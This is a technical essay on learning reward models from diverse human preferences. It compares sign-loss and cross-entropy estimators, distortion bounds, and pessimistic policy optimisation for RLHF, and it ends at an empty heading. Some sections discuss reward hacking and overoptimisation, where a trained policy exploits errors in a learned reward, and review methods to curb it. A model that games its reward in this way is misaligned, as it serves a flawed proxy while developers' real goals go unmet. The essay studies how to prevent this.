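Cross-entropy caps the influence of the people who care most. Aouad and colleagues overstate this effect when they conclude that it ignores those people. If the features are independent with variance 1, the length of w(β)·β rises from 0.21 when β has length 1 to 0.39 when β has length 10, and it never exceeds 0.40. Someone who cares ten times as much as a person whose β has length 1 therefore counts almost twice as much.

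The cap causes bias when people with one view feel more strongly than people with another. In the earlier example with groups (2, −1) and (0, 1), the bias is 13°, which misranks 7% of pairs, mostly near-ties. With these features, using a direction that is off by an angle δ to choose between two responses achieves a fraction cos δ of the possible gain in average utility over choosing at random. A 13° bias therefore loses only 2.6% of that gain.

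Cross-entropy's bias is much larger when two groups' preferences nearly cancel out, but the sign loss can also need far more data in these populations. If the groups' weights are (10, −9) and (−8, 9), the average is still (1, 0), but cross-entropy is off by about 44° and loses 28% of the gain. The sign loss eventually finds the right direction, but it needs about 150 million comparisons to bring its typical error down to 5°, compared with about 20,000 in the milder example, because votes on most pairs are so close to even.

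Cross-entropy's ranking also depends on which pairs the developer collects, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the reward function. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of people. One type values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. Cross-entropy ranks the second response above the first if the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but below the first if the third makes up 4%. Majority votes rank all three in order of average value in both cases. However, only 50.2% of people choose the second response over the first, so it would take about 225,000 votes on that pair to put the result two standard errors above one half.

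### When the slower estimator overtakes

We can calculate how much data the sign loss needs before it beats a biased cross-entropy fit. In the milder two-group example, the large-sample formulas give these root-mean-square errors:

- sign loss: 135°/n^(1/3)
- cross-entropy: √(b² + (190°/√n)²), where b is the bias.

The true b is 13°. The table varies b while keeping the other constants fixed.

| Bias of cross-entropy | Comparisons at which the sign loss overtakes |
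|---|---|
| 13° | 800 |
| 5° | 17,000 |
| 2° | 290,000 |
| 1° | 2.4 million |
| 0.5° | 19 million |

Once cross-entropy's sampling error is small, the crossover is at about (135°/b)³, so halving the bias multiplies the data requirement by eight.

These figures are for two features. With d features, the errors depend roughly on d/n, so the crossover should grow in proportion to the number of free weights if the constants stay the same. For 2,880 features and a bias of 13°, it would be about 2.3 million comparisons instead of 800. Smoothing the sign loss would lower all these numbers. Replacing cross-entropy is therefore most justified when the reward has few features, the dataset is large and the bias is at least several degrees.

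### An experiment with simulated people

The main evidence on the size of the bias in language-model data comes from Aouad and colleagues' experiment with simulated people. They chose 200 personas from a collection of more than 2,500 "digital twins", each built from a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They picked half by clustering the answers to cover different kinds of people, and half at random. They then gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each persona's answers and recorded its probability of choosing each response in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

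The experiment used the average of 200 weight vectors as the truth, each fitted to one persona's recorded probabilities using the 2,880 features from gpt-oss-20b. To create the training data, personas were drawn with replacement, and each draw contributed generated choices on five pairs. The 200 personas don't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly.

The sign estimator cut the angular error from about 63° to 41°. Disagreement with the true ranking fell from roughly 13% of pairs to less than 8% according to the main text, as quoted earlier, but from 11.6% to 8.2% according to a table in the appendix. These are relative improvements of about 40% and 29%. All results are averages over 20 runs, and neither the text nor the table gives confidence intervals.

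The sample size is also unclear. The paper describes 4,000 sampled users with five pairs each, or 20,000 choices, but reports the results for 200,000. This matters because sampling error adds to the angle. With 2,880 independent features of equal variance and a shared weight vector of length 1, sampling error alone would put the cross-entropy estimate about 15° off for 200,000 choices and about 40° off for 20,000.

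To see the effect of more disagreement, Aouad and colleagues moved every persona's weights further from the average. The first column shows the factor by which this multiplied the variance, so a factor of 4 doubles the typical distance from the average.

| Variance | Angle, cross-entropy | Angle, sign | Pairs misranked, cross-entropy | Pairs misranked, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
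| 4× | 65.9° | 43.4° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8× | 70.9° | 47.1° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12× | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

They conclude that disagreement increases the sign estimator's advantage, and the last two columns support this. But the angles hardly depend on disagreement. Extrapolating linearly from the four rows to zero variance gives errors of about 62° and 41°. Cross-entropy would have no bias without disagreement, so most of the 22° gap probably comes from sampling error or differences in training (the tuned learning rate was 100 times higher for the sign loss). The same extrapolation leaves a gap of almost 3 percentage points in misranked pairs. Extrapolating from four points is rough, but a run in which every choice comes from the average persona would settle whether these gaps remain without disagreement.

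The sign estimator also beat a mixture model, which sorts users into groups, fits a Bradley–Terry model to each group and averages the results. This held with two, three and five groups, although the mixture model also used information about which choices came from the same user. With two groups, the mixture model beat ordinary cross-entropy, but with three or five it did worse than with two.

Aouad and colleagues have since tested the method on real human feedback and report that it predicts preferences better than the standard method and several models of user groups. This is evidence that the method works in practice. But the sign loss directly targets the share of wrongly predicted choices, so the method could predict preferences better even if the majority often preferred responses with lower average utility.

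Shirali and colleagues also estimated how much disagreement reduces a reward model's accuracy. They invented three types of user, who prefer long, short and medium-length texts, and relabelled a set of real response pairs accordingly. A standard reward model based on Llama-3-8B agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. When they trained only on labels that all three types agreed on, agreement rose to 93.9%.

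### When both losses choose the wrong response

As an earlier example showed, training with either loss can make the reward model score the wrong response higher when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. To see how strong the minority's feelings must be, suppose response A is worth 1 more than response B to 70% of people, while B is worth M more than A to the other 30% (M was 9 in the earlier example). The share choosing A is 0.7·σ(1) + 0.3·σ(−M), and the cross-entropy reward difference is the log odds of that share.

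| M | Average utility of A minus B | Share choosing A | Reward of A minus B under cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 59.2% | 0.37 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | 0.10 |
| 9 | −2.0 | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| 30 | −8.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |

From M = 3 onwards, B has the higher average utility, but most choices still favour A, so both losses rank A first. The utility differences are not symmetric around their average. With M = 9, 70% of people are 3 above it and 30% are 7 below it. Once more than 68.4% of people mildly prefer A, both losses rank A first however strongly the rest prefer B.

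No other loss can reliably solve this problem using one choice per person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove this in *Distortion of AI Alignment* for people whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and who choose the first of two responses with probability σ(β·(utility difference)), where β measures how reliably choices follow utility. They define a method's distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations.

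The proof uses a population that splits 50 to 50 on every pair of responses. For instance, suppose β = 5 and about 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority's strong preference then exactly balances the majority's weak one. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the votes have the same distribution whichever response is special, so no method can do better than guess which one it is, even with unlimited data.

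As the majority's preference becomes weaker and the number of responses grows, the distortion in this construction approaches

D(β) = (β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. No method that sees one choice per person can guarantee less than D(β). Shirali and colleagues prove a related result for any continuous model of choice: the ranking by average reward can't be learned without information about the annotators.

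The size of an average preference is even harder to learn than its direction. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that with just two people and two options, a method's error in estimating the mean rewards can be arbitrarily large. If 60% of choices favour the first option, both people might prefer it by 0.4, or one might prefer it by 10 while the other prefers the second by 1.4. The average difference is 0.4 in one case and 4.3 in the other. The majority choice still gives the right order, because the preferences of two equally common people always lie symmetrically around their average.

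Even without symmetry, the sign loss has a better worst-case guarantee than cross-entropy whenever one response beats every other by majority. A lemma of Gölz and colleagues implies that if at least half of choices favour response x over response y, the average utility of x is at least 1/D(β) times that of y. A majority winner therefore has at least 1/D(β) times the optimal average utility, which is the best possible worst-case factor. An unrestricted reward model that minimises the sign loss always ranks this response first, because moving it to the top of any ranking corrects errors and creates none. For cross-entropy, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound of D(β)² on the distortion and show that it is at least about twice D(β) when β is large. This argument covers picking a single response, not training a policy with a KL penalty.

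### Response times and repeated choices

Collecting more than one bit from each person can remove the need for the symmetry assumption. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the time a person takes to choose. In its drift-diffusion model, evidence accumulates as a random walk whose average speed v equals the person's utility difference between the two options, and the person chooses when the walk reaches +b or −b. The choice probability is σ(2bv), as in the Bradley–Terry model, but strong preferences also produce faster choices.

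They weight each choice (+1 or −1) according to its response time, so that the average weighted choice equals the average utility difference. With b = 1, a choice made after 0.1 units of time has a weight of about 9, a choice after 0.5 units has a weight of 1, and a choice after 2 units has a weight of almost 0. In the example above, the 30% who strongly prefer B would choose quickly and count for much more. For a linear reward, regressing the weighted choices on the difference vectors recovers the average reward weight vector, including its length, from one anonymous choice per person.

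The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold b, so a cautious person with strong preferences looks like someone who hardly cares. The developer must also estimate b, and the guaranteed limit on the bias of that estimate shrinks slowly, by at most a factor of about four as the data grow from a thousand to a million choices. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on real choices between sooner and later rewards, where it did better than using choices alone. Nobody has yet shown that it works for language-model responses, where people spend much of the time reading. The paper discusses corrections for such delays, but standard preference datasets don't record response times.

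Another option is to ask the same person about the same pair several times. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that ranking by average utility then needs no symmetry. If p is the probability that a person chooses the first response, that person's utility difference is

(1/β)·log(p/(1 − p)) = (1/β)·Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k,

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The term p^k is the probability of choosing the first response k times in a row, so d repeats are enough to estimate the first d terms. The remaining terms shrink exponentially with d. To rank options whose average utilities differ by at least Δ, the number of repeats therefore has to grow only like log(1/Δ), and the paper proves that no method can do with fewer, apart from a constant factor.

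In the example with M = 9, the sum of the first three terms, averaged over people, still ranks A above B, but adding the fourth reverses the order. Four repeats per person would therefore correct the ranking, given enough people. This assumes that repeated choices are independent, but people who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it. Existing datasets also have few votes per person. One from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The paper's test on Arena data used choices simulated from scores fitted to real votes.

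Shirali and colleagues use just two choices from each annotator to estimate how much utility differences vary across people, then correct the likelihood with that variance. The correction is approximate, but it moved the policy closer to the optimum in their simulations.

### Data that would test symmetry

A developer could test symmetry by having people both rate and compare responses, then counting how often the majority prefers the response with the lower average rating. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used a similar design in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, with real people's ratings of four coffees. They trained policies on one simulated comparison per person and measured average utility directly on held-out ratings. The same design would work for language-model responses, but people use rating scales differently, and a scale with a maximum can hide very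 strong preferences, which are the ones most likely to break symmetry.

Repeated choices can test symmetry without rating scales. Suppose many people judge the same closely contested pair five times each, with enough time in between to forget their earlier answers. If symmetry holds and the vote is even, as many people should choose the first response every time as choose the second every time. In the example with M = 9, the vote is 51 to 49, but about 15% of people would choose A every time and 30% would choose B every time. With 200 people, that is about 30 against 60, a difference of more than three standard errors.

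## Optimising a policy against every reward the data allow

Even when symmetry holds, a greedy policy, which is trained on the single best estimate of the reward, drifts towards responses that the estimate overrates. The learned reward can then keep rising while the true reward stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. Developers can guard against this with pessimism, which means choosing the policy with the highest lower bound on its reward instead of the highest estimate.

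### The best worst case

With a linear reward, a policy's expected reward depends only on the average features of its responses. Let v(π) be the average features of policy π minus those of the reference policy. If the true weights are θ, switching from the reference policy to π changes the expected reward by θ·v(π). The pessimistic policy π̂ solves

max over π of [ min over θ in C of θ·v(π) ],

where C is the confidence region.

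Suppose C contains the true weights θ*. Write G(π) = θ*·v(π) for a policy's true gain and L(π) for its worst gain over C.

1. G(π̂) ≥ L(π̂), because θ* is one of the weight vectors in the minimum.
2. L(π̂) ≥ L(π) for every policy π, because π̂ has the highest worst gain.
3. Therefore G(π) − G(π̂) ≤ G(π) − L(π).

The pessimistic policy π̂ falls short of any policy π by at most the gap between π's true gain and its worst gain. This gap is small if the comparisons determine the reward precisely along v(π), even if they leave the gains of other policies uncertain. For the reference policy, v and the gap are both zero, so π̂ is at least as good as the reference policy. If C has 95% coverage, these statements hold for all policies at once in at least 95% of datasets, so searching over many policies causes no winner's curse.

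Greedy training needs much better data than pessimistic training. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contrasts full coverage, where the data cover every policy, with partial coverage, where they cover only the optimal one. Methods without pessimism typically need full coverage. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for direct preference optimisation, and uses an ensemble so that partial coverage is enough.

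### A case where the greedy policy fails

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) applies this argument to preference data. One of its examples has four responses and true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
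| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between responses 1 and 2. The last is between responses 2 and 3, and the annotator picks the worse one, response 2, with probability 27%. When that happens, the maximum likelihood fit gives the first feature a positive weight. The greedy policy then chooses response 1 or 2, which is at least 1 worse than response 4. The expected loss therefore stays at about 0.27 however many times people compare responses 1 and 2. (The theorem states a lower bound of 0.1.)

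Response 3 is now the reference. As long as the region contains the true weights, the worst gains of responses 1 and 2 are at most −0.9 and −1, so the pessimistic policy never chooses them. It chooses response 3 or 4, and with enough data it chooses 4.

Their region is an ellipsoid around the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, which gives the worst gain a simple formula:

θ̂·v − f·√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

Here Σ is the average of XXᵀ over the comparisons, and f shrinks like √(d/n) for d features. (They add a small constant to Σ in case it has no inverse.) The square root is large when the policy changes features that the comparisons barely vary. In the example, only one comparison in n varies the first feature, so the square root grows like √n for responses 1 and 2. This cancels the shrinkage of f, so the penalty does not shrink as n grows. They also prove that, up to a constant factor, no method has a better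 worst-case loss when the data cover the optimal policy equally well. The formula for f contains an unspecified constant and a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward, so in practice a developer would need a tighter region.

The choice of reference also matters. Comparisons give information only about differences in reward, so a lower bound on a single response's reward can be arbitrarily low even when the differences are well known. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao therefore subtract a reference vector from all features, and suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. This leaves the greedy policy unchanged but can change the pessimistic one, contrary to their remark that it does not change the resulting policy. Suppose there is one feature, its weight lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and two responses have feature values 1 and 2. Measured from zero, their worst rewards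 are −0.5 and −1, so the pessimistic choice is the first response. Measured from the second response, the first has a worst gain of −1.5 and the second has 0, so the pessimistic choice is the second. When the data don't determine which response is better, a pessimistic policy defaults to the reference, so the reference should be a policy the developer is willing to keep.

### Pessimistic best-of-N

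Best-of-N sampling improves responses without retraining the language model. The model generates N candidates for a prompt, and the developer uses the one with the highest estimated reward. Liu, Lu and Sun instead pick the candidate with the highest lower confidence limit,

θ̂·φ(x) − q·√(φ(x)ᵀSφ(x)/n),

with S from their model of annotators' rationality. They state that the expected loss against always picking the best candidate is at most a constant times 1/√n, where the constant depends on how well the data cover the best responses.

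The guarantee's constant uses the average features of the best responses across prompts, but the rule takes a separate lower limit for each prompt. The three-step argument therefore gives a weaker guarantee, whose constant is the average of the separate margins. That average is at least as large as the stated constant and can be much larger. The multiplier q weakens the guarantee further, because the proof needs it to cover every direction of the weight vector at once. With the paper's 2,048 features and 95% coverage, q is about 46, compared with 1.96 for a single interval. A developer who wants a guarantee only for 128 candidate responses to one prompt could use about 3.6. The rule also doesn't subtract a reference vector, so its penalty includes uncertainty that all the candidates share.

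The rule was tested on 805 prompts, with responses from a version of Mistral-7B. A separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored the chosen responses in place of human judges.

| N | Best-of-N | Pessimistic best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Pessimism also helped most variants of best-of-N that penalise unusual or short responses. Across all four rules and five values of N, the pessimistic version scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, with gains of about 1% to 2%. The comparisons are far from independent because they share prompts and candidates, and the paper gives no error bars for them. Pessimism did almost nothing to stop what looks like overoptimisation. Between N = 40 and N = 128, the ordinary rule's score falls by 50.5 points and the pessimistic rule's score falls by 50.1.

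### A region of reward directions

All these results use a smooth likelihood. A brief literature search found no work that combines valid inference for the sign loss with policy training. A closely related econometrics paper, *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025), reports lower confidence bounds for policies chosen from treatment data. In one application, with 222 drivers and 81 possible ways of assigning sobriety incentives, the estimates and lower bounds for the chosen policies were only slightly above those for the control group.

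The three-step argument needs only a region that contains the truth, so it applies to the sign loss as well. Let the region contain every direction within an angle w of the estimate, and let φ now be the angle between v and the estimate. A direction at angle α from v gives a gain of |v|·cos α. The region contains directions up to φ + w away from v, so the worst gain is

|v|·cos(φ + w),

where φ + w counts as 180° if it is larger. The region guarantees an improvement over the reference policy only if φ + w is below 90°.

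The table uses the earlier example where everyone has the same weights, with an estimated reward that depends only on detail. It gives the worst gains of three policies when w is the 95% angle for 1,000 comparisons (18°) and for a million (1.8°).

| Policy | Change in (detail, warmth) | Estimated gain | Worst gain, w = 18° | Worst gain, w = 1.8° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1.50, 2.60) | 1.50 | 0.62 | 1.42 |
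| Q | (1.38, 0.24) | 1.38 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| R | (0.87, 4.92) | 0.87 | −0.70 | 0.71 |

The greedy choice is P. With 1,000 comparisons, the pessimistic choice is Q, because P adds a lot of warmth, and warmth could be harmful. With a million comparisons, the pessimistic choice is also P.

In the simulated-persona experiment by Aouad and colleagues, a round region would have to extend at least 41° around the sign estimate, or 63° around the cross-entropy estimate, to contain the true reward. Even a policy that moves exactly along the estimate would then be guaranteed at most 75% of its estimated gain with the sign estimator, and 45% with cross-entropy.

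Pessimism can give a useful guarantee even when almost every pair is undecided. Suppose there are 4,096 independent standard normal features and w is 10°, which leaves practically all pairs undecided. A policy picks the best of 16 responses according to the estimate. For a single prompt, the chosen response scores about 1.77 above average, but its other features differ from the average by a total length of about 64, so φ is 88° and φ + w exceeds 90°. Over many prompts, those other differences cancel out, so φ approaches 0° and the worst gain approaches 1.77·cos 10° = 1.74. The policy is certain to improve responses on average, although almost none of its individual choices is certain to be an improvement. A separate lower limit for each response, as in pessimistic best-of-N, does not show this average improvement.

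Pessimism sometimes has little effect when the region is round. If the features of the reference policy's responses are independent and normal with variance 1, moving their mean by v requires a KL divergence of at least ½|v|². For a move of a given length, this minimum is the same in every direction, so the policy maximises its worst-case reward by moving along the estimate, as in greedy training. With a penalty of τ·KL and a reward direction of length 1, pessimism only shortens the move from 1/τ to cos(w)/τ. This is equivalent to raising τ in greedy training by about 5% for w = 18°, or 33% for w = 41°.

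### Features that the comparisons barely vary

Pessimism changes the direction of the move when the region is elongated. Suppose a third feature, humour, varies only an eighth as much as warmth in the comparisons but is otherwise like it. Dividing a feature by eight and multiplying its weight by eight leaves every ranking unchanged, so the uncertainty in humour's weight is eight times that in warmth's.

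Fix the weight of detail at 1, and let the region be an ellipse in which warmth's weight extends to ±0.1 and humour's to ±0.8. The worst gain is then

v₁ − √((0.1·v₂)² + (0.8·v₃)²),

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the changes in detail, warmth and humour. The last column of the table uses a round region that extends to ±0.8 in both weights.

| Policy | Change in (detail, warmth, humour) | Estimated gain | Worst gain, elongated region | Worst gain, round region |
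|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | (1, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Funny | (1.2, 0, 1) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Very funny | (1.4, 0, 2) | 1.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The pessimistic choice is the warm policy under the elongated region but the funny policy under the round one, which makes warmth as uncertain as humour. The round region contains the true reward whenever the elongated one does, so a developer who reports only the largest angle keeps the guarantee but may get a worse policy. If the comparisons never varied humour, the data would allow any weight on it, and the pessimistic policy would keep average humour at the reference level.

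Some evidence suggests that policies do exploit such features. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained reward models on a compressed representation that keeps information about preferences and discards the rest. They measured how far each response lies from the reference model's responses by the Mahalanobis distance,

√((s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ)),

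where s is the response's representation, and μ and Σ are now the mean and covariance of the reference model's representations. This distance has the same form as the penalty of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, and it too weights changes heavily in directions with little variation. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model lay unusually far out.

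Miao and colleagues then subtracted a multiple of this distance from the reward when training Llama2-7B. On harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to one trained without the penalty in 39% of cases, and preferred the other policy in 16%. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 28% and 24%. Compared with a policy trained on the same reward model with a KL penalty, it was preferred in 30% of cases and the other policy in 24% for harmlessness, and in 57% and 13% for helpfulness.

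They describe the penalty as equivalent to pessimism in the compressed representation. But Σ here describes how the reference responses vary, while a confidence region depends on how the two responses in each comparison differ. If a feature varies a lot between prompts but hardly at all within pairs, the penalty on it would be small even though the comparisons provide little information about its weight. The outlier pattern also didn't appear in standard reward models.

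New comparisons can shorten the region of rewards the data allow in the direction where it is longest. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest asking about the pair whose feature difference X has the largest XᵀΣ⁻¹X, because the existing data cover that difference worst. For the sign loss, the pair should also be nearly tied in reward.

### The missing scale

An angular region can rank directions of movement but can't determine how far to move. Doubling v doubles the worst-case gain, so whenever that gain is positive, a larger move scores higher. The KL penalty normally limits the move, but the sign loss doesn't determine the reward's length, so there is no scale for weighing reward against distance from the reference policy.

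With independent normal features of variance 1 and a known direction, the true objective for a move of length |v| is ℓ|v| − ½τ|v|², where ℓ is the length of the average weight vector. The best move has length ℓ/τ. A developer who assumes twice the true value of ℓ moves twice as far and gains nothing over not training, and one who assumes three times the true value does worse than not training.

The missing length also affects the minimum over the region. Doubling the length of one direction in the region doubles the gains and losses it assigns, so that direction has more influence on the worst case. The choice of lengths cannot change whether a policy is certain to improve, but it can change which policy has the best worst case. One reasonable convention is to rescale every candidate reward to have the same standard deviation over the reference policy's responses.

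For nonlinear rewards, even the set of possible policies depends on more than the ranking. Aouad and colleagues show that two rewards with the same ranking give the same optimal policies if there is no KL penalty. With a penalty, they show only that the trained policy gives better responses higher probability if the reference policy already does.

There are several ways to supply the missing scale.

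- **Set a KL budget.** The developer picks the policy with the best worst gain among those within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. This needs no reward length, but the developer must choose the budget.
- **Fit the length separately.** The developer keeps the sign estimator's direction and fits one number, the length, by cross-entropy. This works if everyone has the same weights. In the earlier two-group example, the fitted length is about 0.61 when the true one is 1, because disagreement makes choices look noisier. The error is on the safe side: in the normal example, a policy that moves 61% as far as it should still gets 85% of the possible net gain.
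- **Use unanimous labels.** Suppose one person from each of two equally large groups judges every pair, and the developer keeps the pairs on which they agree. If their utility differences are Δ₁ and Δ₂, the odds that they agree on the first response instead of the second are e^(Δ₁ + Δ₂). The log odds are twice the average utility difference, so they give its size as well as its sign, without the symmetry assumption.
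- **Test the trained policies.** The developer trains with several budgets and asks people to compare the results with the reference policy's responses. A win rate of 55% is two standard errors above one half after 400 independent comparisons.

Shirali and colleagues explain why ordinary data can't correct the fitted length. They prove that no method that minimises an average loss over single anonymous choices can, in general, recover how much utility differences vary between people, even with unlimited data. They get round this by using agreement between labels, but the developer must know the groups, and few pairs are unanimous when there are many groups. With ten groups and evenly split choices, only 0.2% of pairs would be unanimous.

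Setting a few budgets and testing the resulting policies seems the most practical option, because it requires the fewest assumptions about people. But a win rate, like the sign loss, ignores how strong preferences are. A policy that is slightly better on most prompts and far worse on a few could therefore pass the test and still lower average utility.

### What the cube-root rate changes

The guarantee shrinks more slowly. The true direction and the worst direction both lie within an angle w of the estimate, so they are at most 2w apart, and their unit vectors differ by at most 2·sin w. The pessimistic policy therefore loses at most 2|v|·sin w compared with any policy π, where v is π's change in average features. The table gives this bound as a multiple of |v|, using the 95% angles from the example where everyone has the same weights.

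| Comparisons | Sign loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 64,000 | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.063 | 0.0087 |

With d features, the factor √(d/n) in the guarantee of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao becomes roughly (d/n)^(1/3).

The reward actually lost can be much smaller than the bound. If the policy can move equally easily in every direction, an estimated direction that is off by an angle δ loses a fraction 1 − cos δ of the possible gain. This is about δ²/2 for small angles, or 5% at 18°. The lost fraction then shrinks like n^(−2/3) for the sign loss and 1/n for an unbiased cross-entropy fit. The sign loss's slower rate matters most when the developer has to choose among a few very different policies, because a small error in the direction can then change which one is chosen.

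The minimum is also harder to compute when the region is built by testing directions on held-out comparisons. An ellipsoid gives a closed formula, but this region requires the same hard search as checking whether a pair is decided. Using the finite list of reward models from the discussion of held-out tests avoids this search. The developer drops the models that the test rejects, rescales the rest to a common standard deviation, and trains the policy to maximise the smallest gain over the remaining models. The guarantee then applies, up to the unknown scale, to the reward given by the best model on the list, not to average utility.

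## Does a conservative policy need valid coverage?

The guarantee in the previous section requires a region that contains the true reward with a known probability. Most developers who train cautious policies don't have such a region. They subtract a penalty wherever some warning signal is high, and tune the size of the penalty until the policy behaves well.

### The case for a rough warning signal

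To stop a policy from exploiting errors in the learned reward, a developer needs to know where the errors are likely to be largest. Intervals can have valid coverage without showing this. Suppose every response gets an interval of the same width, and 95% of these intervals contain the true reward. Subtracting the half-width lowers every score equally, so the policy doesn't change. Now suppose the intervals are ten times too narrow but are widest where the reward model errs most. Few of them contain the true reward, but subtracting ten times the half-width would work well, and the developer tunes the size of the penalty anyway.

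A theorem by Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, supports this view. They assume that each response's estimated reward has an independent normal error, and they compare a policy that ignores the error variances with one that moves less when the variance is high. The cautious policy is no more likely than the other to do worse than the reference policy. Multiplying all the variances by the same number changes how far the policy moves but not its direction (unless some probability reaches zero), so only the relative variances matter here. In their example with three responses, the worst response has the most uncertain estimate. Ignoring the variances gives a 39% chance of doing worse than the reference policy, and using them cuts this to 0.15%.

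The largest reduction in reward hacking in practice, up to 93.6%, comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), though it was measured in simple grid worlds and not in language models. The method discounts rewards when an ensemble's value estimates disagree or when simulated annotators do. Singha assumes that the expected error in the reward is at most some increasing function of these two kinds of disagreement. This assumption is weaker than coverage because the function can be unknown. But it still rules out large errors where both kinds of disagreement are low, and a policy trained for long enough may find those errors.

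### Spread across an ensemble

The most common warning signal is disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. Developers usually penalize it by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or variance from each response's mean score. A harsher rule uses the ensemble's lowest score instead.

An interval of about two standard deviations around the mean roughly covers the score that another model trained the same way would give. It covers the true reward only if the models share no error.

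*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles with Bayesian methods and finds that model size and initialisation matter most. It checks calibration by turning reward intervals into bounds on preference probabilities and comparing the average bounds with people's choices. This check penalises only bounds that are too tight, so bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would pass. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts how often the intervals for two responses don't overlap and are in the right order.

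An ensemble can work even when it is too small for its guarantee to hold. Barla and colleagues train each member on a separate part of the data by direct preference optimisation. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any member gives it, after an adjustment for the prompt. With ordinary direct preference optimisation, the win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, whereas with the ensemble it rose and levelled off. Their proof of pessimism requires at least 3.5·log(|X|·|A|²/δ) members, where |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and responses and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Even one prompt, ten responses and δ = 5% would require 27 members. In the experiments, two or three were enough, and for two of the language models adding more made the policy worse because each member had less data.

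### Quantiles and conformal calibration

Ensembles take a lot of compute, so in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a single reward model that predicts a range of rewards.

1. The model predicts several quantiles of the label that a response would receive. For the 90% quantile, predicting 1 too low costs 0.9 and predicting 1 too high costs 0.1. The cheapest prediction therefore has 90% of labels below it.
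2. Neighbouring quantiles divide the scale into gaps. For each response in a held-out calibration set, the algorithm finds the smallest number of gaps m such that the narrowest run of m adjacent gaps contains the actual label.
3. With 999 calibration responses and a target of 90%, the algorithm takes the 900th smallest of these numbers.
4. For a new response, the interval is the narrowest run of that many gaps.

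The last two steps are a form of conformal prediction. If the new response comes from the same distribution as the calibration responses, its own m is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the interval contains its label at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the predicted quantiles are poor. (The proof also needs each run to contain the shorter ones, which can fail if annotators split into two camps.)

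The guarantee applies to a label, such as a helpfulness rating, not to average utility. If half of raters give a response 1 and half give it 5, the interval stays wide even when the average of 3 is known precisely. If raters consistently overrate flattering answers, the interval can be narrow and contain every label while excluding the response's true value.

Pan and colleagues use the widths in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces each according to how far its reward is above the group's average. In their example, a padded response gets a spurious score of 20 while a good one gets 8. The group's average is 9, so ordinary GRPO discourages the good response. Their method multiplies each response's deviation from the average by

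signal variance/(signal variance + noise variance),

where the noise variance comes from the interval's width and the signal variance is what remains of the group's variance after subtracting the average noise.

The scale of the intervals matters because of that subtraction. For normal noise, an interval's full width is 2z standard deviations, where z is 1.645 for 90% coverage. The formula divides the width by z alone, so its estimate of the noise variance is four times too large. If noise accounts for 30% of a group's variance, the formula estimates 120%, the estimated signal falls to almost zero, and the group hardly affects training.

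The reported experiments test predictions on fixed datasets, although the abstract also claims that the method reduces reward hacking. On the half of the helpfulness test data with the narrowest intervals, the model explains 54.3% of the variance in ratings. A model without uncertainty estimates explains 35.7% on a random half, and the best competing method explains 52.7% on its own narrowest half. The interval widths therefore help identify unreliable predictions, at least among responses like those in the training data.

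### A formula for the penalty

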